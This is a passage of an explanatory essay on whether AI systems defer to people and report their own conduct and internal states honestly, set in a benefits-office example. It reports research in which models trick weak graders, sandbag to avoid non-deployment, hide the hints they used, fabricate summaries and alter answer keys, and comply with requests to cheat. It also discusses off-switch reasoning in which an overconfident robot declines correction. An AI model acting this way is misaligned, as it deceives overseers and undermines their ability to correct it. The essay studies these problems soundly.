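The Delegate Game assumes that the system's goal is for the team to do well. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system whose goal is to do what is best for a person would let that person stop it. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

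Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it otherwise, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot gains from waiting because the person's choice reveals whether the action is good.

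Mistakes by the person reduce this gain. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e.

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 4.6, and at 25% it is worth 2.5. Above about 43%, its value is negative, and the robot should switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she would stop the good action 27% of the time and allow the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.4.

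Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

The same reasoning is dangerous if the car is wrong to be so sure. Suppose the robot in the earlier example wrongly puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%. It expects 9.7 from acting at once and about 9.4 from waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time, so it acts. If the true chance is 60%, the expected value is −2 for acting and 5.3 for waiting. In this game, a robot therefore has a reason to accept correction only while its uncertainty is roughly right, and that reason is missing for overconfident robots, which most need correcting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling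 game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so developers should not build such systems from models that fail to represent uncertainty.

The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and the robot does not, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out. People often lack this knowledge. The caseworker, for example, does not know whether the refusal is right until he opens the payslips. If he signs whatever the assistant sends him, his approval carries no information, and waiting for it is no better than acting at once.

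A proof about a robot that wants what is best for a person does not show that any existing system has that aim. A language model may leave a decision to someone because its training rewarded that behaviour in similar conversations. In that case, it might stop deferring when the wording changes, just as OLMo 3 stopped abstaining.

Perhaps the deepest objection is that people can have a right to decide even when they are not the better judge. In the off-switch game, the robot waits only because the person's choice is informative. If it became a better judge than the office's managers, it would have no reason, on this argument, to wait for them. But the managers answer to the public for how the office treats claimants, which gives them a claim to decide even then. A designer who accepts this would have to add a separate requirement that the robot defer to them.

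### Deferring on moral questions

The off-switch game concerns uncertainty about what is worth doing, while the tests of abstention score models on questions with known answers. The difference would matter if the office's rule counted a refund of overpaid rent as income. The assistant might then be 99% sure that the rule required a refusal but have good reason to doubt that refusing was fair. If its threshold for handing over the decision depended only on accuracy, it would still send the letter.

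The probability p has no obvious meaning for the moral question. It could be the chance that the office's managers would agree with the refusal after discussing it. Experimenters could measure that, but it is a prediction of the managers' opinions, and they might all be wrong. It could instead be the assistant's confidence that the refusal is fair, but there are no agreed answers to calibrate that confidence against.

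Experimenters could still test whether a model notices such conflicts without settling who is right. They could mix sound rules with self-defeating ones, as in a test of endorsement, and see which files the assistant passes on. Some of the ordinary files should include a distressing letter, to check that the assistant does not refer every sad story. The experimenters would also have to decide who should receive the referred files. A file should go to whoever makes the fewest mistakes if the doubt is about arithmetic, and probably to someone with the authority to change the rule if the doubt is about its fairness.

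## Tests of whether models report accurately on their own conduct and internal states

Whoever receives a file from the assistant will probably ask why it passed the file on, just as the woman might ask why it drafted a refusal. The assistant will give a reason in either case, but people who ask for one want to know what actually led to the decision. A reason unconnected to that is of little use, because the assistant could make up a plausible story afterwards to defend an approval as easily as a refusal.

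*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a testable definition of a faithful explanation. Researchers add a detail to a case and see whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if, and only if, adding it changed the decision. Suppose the office adds a note to a file that the assistant would approve, saying the claimant was rude on the phone. If the assistant now refuses and cites only her income, its explanation is unfaithful, even if what it says about her income is true. The explanation is also unfaithful if the assistant still approves but lists her rudeness among its reasons. The test is coarse, because the note might cut the probability of approval from 97% to 60% without changing the decision, but researchers can run it without looking inside the model.

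Models often don't report what influenced their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Newer models also solve more hard problems without writing out the steps, so visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

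### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to admit when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. It works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and the training system rewards the answer as usual, for qualities such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message asks for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
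3. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete and accurate it is.
4. That score counts only towards the confession. The reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits.

Under the training method described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model that cheats and then confesses keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. The paper compares this to a tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

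The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easier way to satisfy it. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that properly passes its tests and a 50% chance of tricking them, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, and the judge can easily check that. As long as an honest admission convinces the judge more than half the time, it is more likely to be rewarded than a denial.

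OpenAI tested a model's confessions of its own failures using a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with set sentence lengths, such as a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

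In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI appears to give this as a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. The share of breaches left unconfessed would be 22% if the model broke instructions in a fifth of its answers, and about 9% if it did so in half of them.

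Nearly all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. That eases the concern about deliberate lying, but it makes confessions less useful to the benefits office. An assistant that mistakenly counted back pay as income would list the income rule among its instructions and report that it had followed it.

Barak and colleagues found another kind of incomplete confession in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In the test, a model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. Training seemed to make the confessions on this test worse. When the researchers read them, they found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. They also accept that confessions, which follow a fixed format, may not reveal problems that nobody thought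 to ask about.

### Whether confession training makes a model more honest

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that greater honesty explains OpenAI's results. Marks argues that a model learns little about honesty from cases where it would have told the truth anyway, and OpenAI's training tasks gave GPT-5 Thinking no obvious reason to lie in a confession. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, reported that the team had checked the model's failed confessions from before the training and found no deliberate omissions there either.

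Barak and colleagues' own comparison fits this criticism. After training, the model was more likely to say that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred, but it may only have become more thorough. Wu points out that the judge had different instructions in the tests than in training, so the model had probably not just learned to satisfy one set of grading instructions. He also argues that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

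Thoroughness may be enough for a caseworker who wants to know what went wrong with a letter, but honesty matters more when a model has been trained to conceal something. Marks's group trained models to report honestly on their answers, which raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings, three of which involved models that researchers had trained to lie. Reserving a special part of the output for honest statements, which is roughly what a confession is, worked no better than training the assistant to be honest in general, because the models told the same lies in the reserved part. Marks would like to see OpenAI repeat its experiment in a setting where the model gives dishonest confessions before training.

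It is also unclear where the information in a confession comes from. A model can reread its answer and find that the sentences have the wrong number of words, but any other model could do the same. A confessing model can also draw on the internal activity that produced its answer. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps, for example by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

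### Planting a concept in a model

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing that state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called concept injection. To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers that can be added to the model's activations at a layer, one of the successive stages in which the model processes text. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject thoughts into them, injected a concept, and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about.

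Adding "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread", whether or not it notices anything. So Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models tested claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

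Lindsey also tested whether a model treats an output as its own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal activity, as well as the text, to judge whether it meant to say something. This is about as close as these experiments come to the self-awareness condition that Sebastián and Farina discuss. The result also means that someone with access to a model's activations could get it to take responsibility for a word it had not chosen.

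Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection that says people also make up part of what they report about their minds.

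Some of the apparent detection of injected thoughts came from a tendency to answer yes. Under one strong injection, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected an injected thought, so the tendency does not explain all of the apparent detection. The tendency is a bigger problem in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes to any question.

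Denials are no easier to interpret. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests, and the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that developers' training teaches models to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. So if a caseworker asked the assistant whether anything unusual had affected its decision, a "no" might depend more on the assistant's training and prompt than on what had happened.

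The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect little from such reports. Models spend most of their training predicting text that people wrote, which doesn't require them to examine their own activations or to treat "I" in a text as referring to them. The results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* partly answer this argument. After the first stage of training, Gemma could not tell injections from ordinary trials. Another model, whose developers had published its intermediate versions, gained the ability when they began training it to prefer some answers to others. So later training can produce abilities that predicting people's text does not. The essay also argues that a model that learns one introspective task need not be good at others, which seems harder to answer.

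### Internal tampering and altered input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel questioned whether models in these experiments detect a change in their internal states or only notice that something about the trial is strange. To separate the two explanations, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. A model that can monitor its internal states should be able to tell these trials from real injections.

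With only two answers available, "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B detected injections much as Lindsey's models had. But Llama also answered "injected thought" when its prompt had been altered. This was a minor mistake, because altering the prompt is also interference and "injected thought" was the only answer that reported any. Singh and colleagues therefore added "altered text" as a third answer. Llama's performance then fell to near chance, and it chose "injected thought" too often. Gemma could not tell the two kinds of interference apart either, and mostly answered "nothing".

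Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Lindsey found that those models could copy out a sentence while naming a different concept injected over the same words, so they can keep an injected concept separate from what they are reading. But that task did not require them to identify the kind of interference, and they might have failed the test with three answers too.

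Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, a model saw short descriptions of actions, each labeled according to how strongly the model's activations matched a pattern for wrongdoing, and then had to label new descriptions. Models did well, but they could have done so by judging whether each action was wrong, without any access to their activations. When the researchers used a pattern unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

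They also object more generally that every answer a model gives depends on its activations. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as negative, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the one producing the answer, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find it. That standard is reasonable for claims about self-awareness, but answerability may require less. The woman needs the assistant's explanation to depend on what caused the refusal, which could happen without a separate monitoring process.

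### Information that models have but do not report

A model might fail to report a change to its activations because the change leaves no usable trace, or because the trace does not affect what it writes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, separated these possibilities in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations in some trials, left them alone in others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance, and the overall AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. But in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, probes (simple classifiers trained on the same activations) could tell whether a change had been made with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

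One of the untrained models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence was noticeably lower when Ferrara had altered its activations. An office that kept only the answers would have missed this difference.

In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a model's success on an introspection test can also mislead. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked the model which one it was. After base training, the model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time. But early in training, when the model was still guessing, a probe could already find the sentence with 98.3% accuracy. Even in a network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The task is therefore easy, because the architecture alone carries a trace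 of the change forward. The trained model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a different layer.

None of these experiments involves asking a model why it made a decision. In a test more relevant to the benefits office, experimenters would inject a concept such as dishonesty while the assistant was deciding a claim. They would look for files in which the injection turned an approval into a refusal, then ask the assistant why it refused those claims. If it cited the claimant's income, it would have justified the refusal without reporting what caused it.

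### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict where they are likely to go wrong. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on tasks. In one, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of several academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

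Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject. Across all the evaluations and models, the average correlations were:

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
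| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at picking out their own tendencies. When a high rate would be harmful, putting the question in the second person lowered models' estimates by about 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general.

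If all models behaved alike, a general theory of AI assistants would be all the self-knowledge there was to have. That is nearly true of which subjects models find hard. But models differ a great deal in how well they follow a company's policies when acting as agents, and their predictions about themselves were still weak there, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. (They saw only the start of each task, so they also had to guess how a long interaction would go.)

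The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an earlier, more encouraging result, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training could improve self-prediction, but only for the behaviour it covered. The training also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before. For the benefits office, counting mistakes in past files would be a better guide than asking the assistant how often it gets irregular payments wrong.

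### Self-criticism after a mistake

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee studied how six leading models explain their mistakes. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, and the youngest had written the most formal answer. Each model matched the answers to the writers' ages and genders and said how confident it was. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

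DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. A word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, or 60%, compared with at most 19% for any other model. When the models had no information about where the answers came from, DeepSeek also had the lowest accuracy, at 23% (guessing would give 33%), and the highest average confidence, at 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%.

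The link between self-criticism and low accuracy is not surprising, because a model that makes more mistakes has more errors to criticise. But GPT-4o, an older model, was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, and almost as confident, at 86%, yet mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. The amount of self-criticism therefore seems to depend more on a model's style than on how well it judged the answers.

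DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been correct. The model attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, as we would expect if it relied on a stereotype about formal writing. But anyone who saw the three texts, the wrong guesses and the right ages could have reached the same diagnosis, so it isn't evidence that the model had access to what produced its choices. The study also doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its mistakes, because each session started afresh. Lee suggests repeating the task within the same session to see whether the model does better.

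The study used only three texts on one topic, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how models judge other writing. Lee also measured self-criticism by counting words, without having people read the explanations to decide which were really self-critical. The study still shows that a model can admit bias fluently without being any more reliable.

### Reports on finished work

People who give an AI system a long task often see only its final report, which can mislead them. Lee used AI tools for some of the coding and analysis in the study of the students' answers. The tools fabricated a summary of a code review, invented a quotation as supporting evidence, and altered an answer key without saying so. Lee caught these errors by checking the work by hand. A single project does not show how common such errors are.

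An assistant at the benefits office might truthfully report that it had drafted forty letters but not mention that it couldn't open one claimant's payslips. The caseworker would have no reason to question that claimant's letter unless the office's software kept its own record of which files had opened.

A model's report can also overstate its results. The model might have misjudged them, perhaps partly through self-attribution bias, or judged them correctly but described them too favourably. Asking the same model to assess the raw results in a new conversation could help show which happened.

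## Experiments with people who blame, delegate to or supervise AI systems

When an assistant's report leaves out a file it could not open, the caseworker has to notice the omission. If he doesn't, other people will decide whom to blame. Researchers have run experiments on whether people notice an AI system's mistakes, whom they blame for them, and whether people behave less honestly when they hand a task to a machine. Most of the experiments on blame ask participants to judge short written stories, called vignettes.

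### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) had Americans read about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, while a second watches and can take over, and either can be a person or a machine. In some stories the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In others the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both have made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales.

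*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), reports average blame ratings from a first study with 786 participants. When only the backup driver made a mistake, the ratings were similar for a person (87) and a machine (84). When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. A human driver was rated 78 and the machine backup 53, while a machine driver was rated 57 and the human backup 73. When two machines made the same mistakes, each was rated about 68, so sharing the car with a person lowered a machine's rating.

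This gap varied widely between samples. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 in a later one, in which 375 people read realistic newspaper articles. When the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points. This smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it only weakly supports the prediction by Awad and colleagues that juries will be too lenient with carmakers.

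### Causing harm, deserving blame and deserving punishment

Participants in the early car studies answered the questions about cause and blame so similarly that the researchers pooled the answers. Other experiments give reasons to treat cause, blame and punishment separately.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two surveys of about 200 people each on bail decisions, using the records of real defendants in Florida. An AI program or a human judge advised on bail in the first survey and decided it in the second. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human at least 0.2 points higher than the AI on the kinds of responsibility that come with a job, such as having the authority and skills for it. They did not reliably distinguish the two on causing the outcome, deserving blame or owing compensation. But blame and compensation were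 also the kinds of responsibility they were least willing to assign to either, which may have left little room for a difference to appear.

Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself, and they demanded this as much of AI decision-makers as of human ones. Answerability involves this same demand, and people evidently make it without first settling whether the decision reflects anything Smith would call a judgement.

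*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger survey, in which 3,315 Americans each read about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the person, although participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for the person). They also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy anyone's desire for retribution, and most opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay compensation. This looks like Danaher's retribution gap, because people wanted a punishment that they did not expect to work. However, the wish to punish machines was only moderate, and some of it may have arisen because the questionnaire offered punishment as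 an answer.

Neither survey covered AI agents that choose their own way of doing a task. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's blame averaged 78 and the user's 45. In a second study, with about 160 people, one group read that the user had ordered the hack. That group rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. They still rated the AI at 62 as a cause, so they thought it had helped cause the harm but was less to blame for it. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, its blame was no higher than when it chose only the method.

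These stories give the person and the AI different parts to play. In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the parts, which makes it possible to compare blame for the same conduct:

| Conduct | Blame if a person does it | Blame if an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks because the other ordered it | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
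| Is asked only to make money and decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every row, the person gets at least 20 points more than the AI agent. So people may blame an AI agent more than its user, as they did in the first story, while still judging it less harshly than a person who had done the same thing. The caseworker is somewhat like the user who asks only for money, since he wanted a letter but didn't want it to be wrong. Unlike anyone in the hacking stories, though, he approved the result by signing the letter.

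People do not always punish more when they assign more responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could spend some of their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. Compared with people who had received no advice, they punished those who had been advised to be selfish less and those who had ignored advice to be generous more. They rated people as more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from another person, but did not punish them more. If this carries over to the workplace, following an AI's bad advice would be excused about as much as following a colleague's.

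### Apologies and admissions of doubt

If an AI system apologises or says it was unsure, that might change whom people blame, but most research on apologies measures trust instead. The review *AI Apology* (2024) reports that systems that blame themselves generally win back more trust than systems that do not, and that blaming the user works badly. In one pair of studies, however, machine-like systems did better by blaming something else. None of this shows that an apology from the assistant would make the woman at the benefits office less angry with the caseworker or the office, since she could trust the assistant again and still blame them.

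*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides slightly more direct evidence on doubt. In the study, 136 American clinicians rated from 0 to 5 how responsible each of five parties was in four cases where an AI system's prescription had harmed a patient. Overall, they held organisations, such as the health system and the AI company, more responsible than individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the system had passed the case to a clinician for review. But in those cases the clinician had also agreed with the system's choice, which could explain the change just as well as the system's doubt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the clinician's conduct the same and vary only the confidence the system expressed.

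If expressing doubt does shift responsibility to the reader, a supplier could protect itself by having the assistant mark every letter "60% confident". Identical labels would not help the caseworker choose which files to open.

### What delegating does to honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on people who hand a task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report 2". Some chose a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and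 "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let them choose whether to delegate, which about half did.

| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing example reports | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
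| By setting a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly a person has to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to lie without telling it to, and so keep a better opinion of themselves than someone who has to write "if it is a 2, report 6". The 15% partly reflects the scoring, which counted any setting other than full accuracy as cheating, though a person who moved the dial one notch might not have thought of it that way. But the pattern remained when the researchers looked at how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones.

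The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary sentences, as most people now do with AI systems. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, about the same share as with written rules, though independent raters put it at 40%. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% when instructing people.

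The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although complying paid more. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The newest of these models date from 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

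This suggests that the benefits office faces a risk besides arithmetic errors. Some caseworkers would object if a manager told them to find reasons to refuse people, but a manager who set the assistant a target for lower spending would not have to give that instruction openly and might meet no objection. The experiments involved cents rather than people's rent, so they cannot show how many managers would do this.

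Delegation does not make people behave worse in every setting. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people played economic games in which a language model could decide for them. People behaved about as prosocially towards the model when a person had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on the study's index). An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that delegating made people more cooperative. Neither experiment let people use the machine to tell a profitable lie, so these results are compatible with Köbis and colleagues' explanation. Of Köbis and colleagues' participants, 74% said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, and the researchers suggest making that the default.

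### Whether a reviewer catches the mistakes

Offices that use AI for decisions usually have a person make the final check, and some laws require it. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Ackerman found much the same when language models had a teammate in the Delegate Game.

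The files with missing payslips in the earlier example show how this can happen. The assistant made 30 mistakes in 100 of them, and the caseworker, working alone, made 40. If he reviews the assistant's drafts, corrects 5 of the wrong ones and spoils 10 of the right ones, 35 mistakes remain. That is fewer than he would make alone, but more than if the office sent the drafts unreviewed. In the meta-analysis, combinations of a person and an AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when that was the AI, and better when it was the person. They also tended to do worse on decisions, but not on creative tasks such as writing. The caseworker's review is therefore most promising for irregular payments, which he handles better than the assistant does.

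People who supervise an AI system may follow its recommendations even when they are wrong. This tendency is called automation bias, and it can be strong among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

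Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Both trials compare bad advice with good advice, so part of each drop comes from losing useful help. They do not show how the doctors would have done without advice.

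*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the most relevant evidence for a benefits office. Its Dutch experiments tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more readily in samples of 605 and 904 people, or in a later sample of 1,345 civil servants. These results are evidence against any special deference to machines, but they don't show that review is reliable, because a caseworker who trusts the assistant as much as he trusts an experienced colleague may still not check the payslips.

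Changing what the reviewer sees might help. The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey wanted a system to list the competing options when a case was truly ambiguous. If the system was unsure because it had seen too few similar cases, they preferred that it show no recommendation. The researchers argue that this would protect against automation bias, since doctors would have no recommendation to defer to. The survey measured clinicians' preferences, not how many errors they catch, so the idea still needs a trial.

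### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which shields the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Longo (2026) argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms in disaster response, that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has assigned responsibilities to particular roles beforehand. Longo adds that putting someone in the loop does not amount to meaningful human control if that person cannot understand or contest what the system does.

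The first death of a pedestrian in an automated car crash partly fits Elish's idea. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit a woman. Neither the car nor its backup driver detected the need to brake in time. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while press coverage focused on the driver's distraction. But Elish's idea concerns people who could hardly have prevented the failure, and this driver might have prevented the crash by watching the road.

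The same qualification applies to Awad and colleagues' stories, in which the human had the job of driving or intervening and did it badly. People blamed the human more when both the human and the car failed, but this doesn't show that they ignore how little the human could do. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues that suggests they don't. People in that study held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. A direct test for the benefits office would keep the caseworker's mistake the same and vary his workload. If people blamed him as much when he had forty files to check as when he had four, he would be in a moral crumple zone.

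The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for the opposite tendency, in which people blame the technology for a harm and the companies and officials who built it or chose to use it escape blame. The two tendencies can follow one another, because people who first blame a machine shift the blame elsewhere once they learn that the machine cannot be held responsible.

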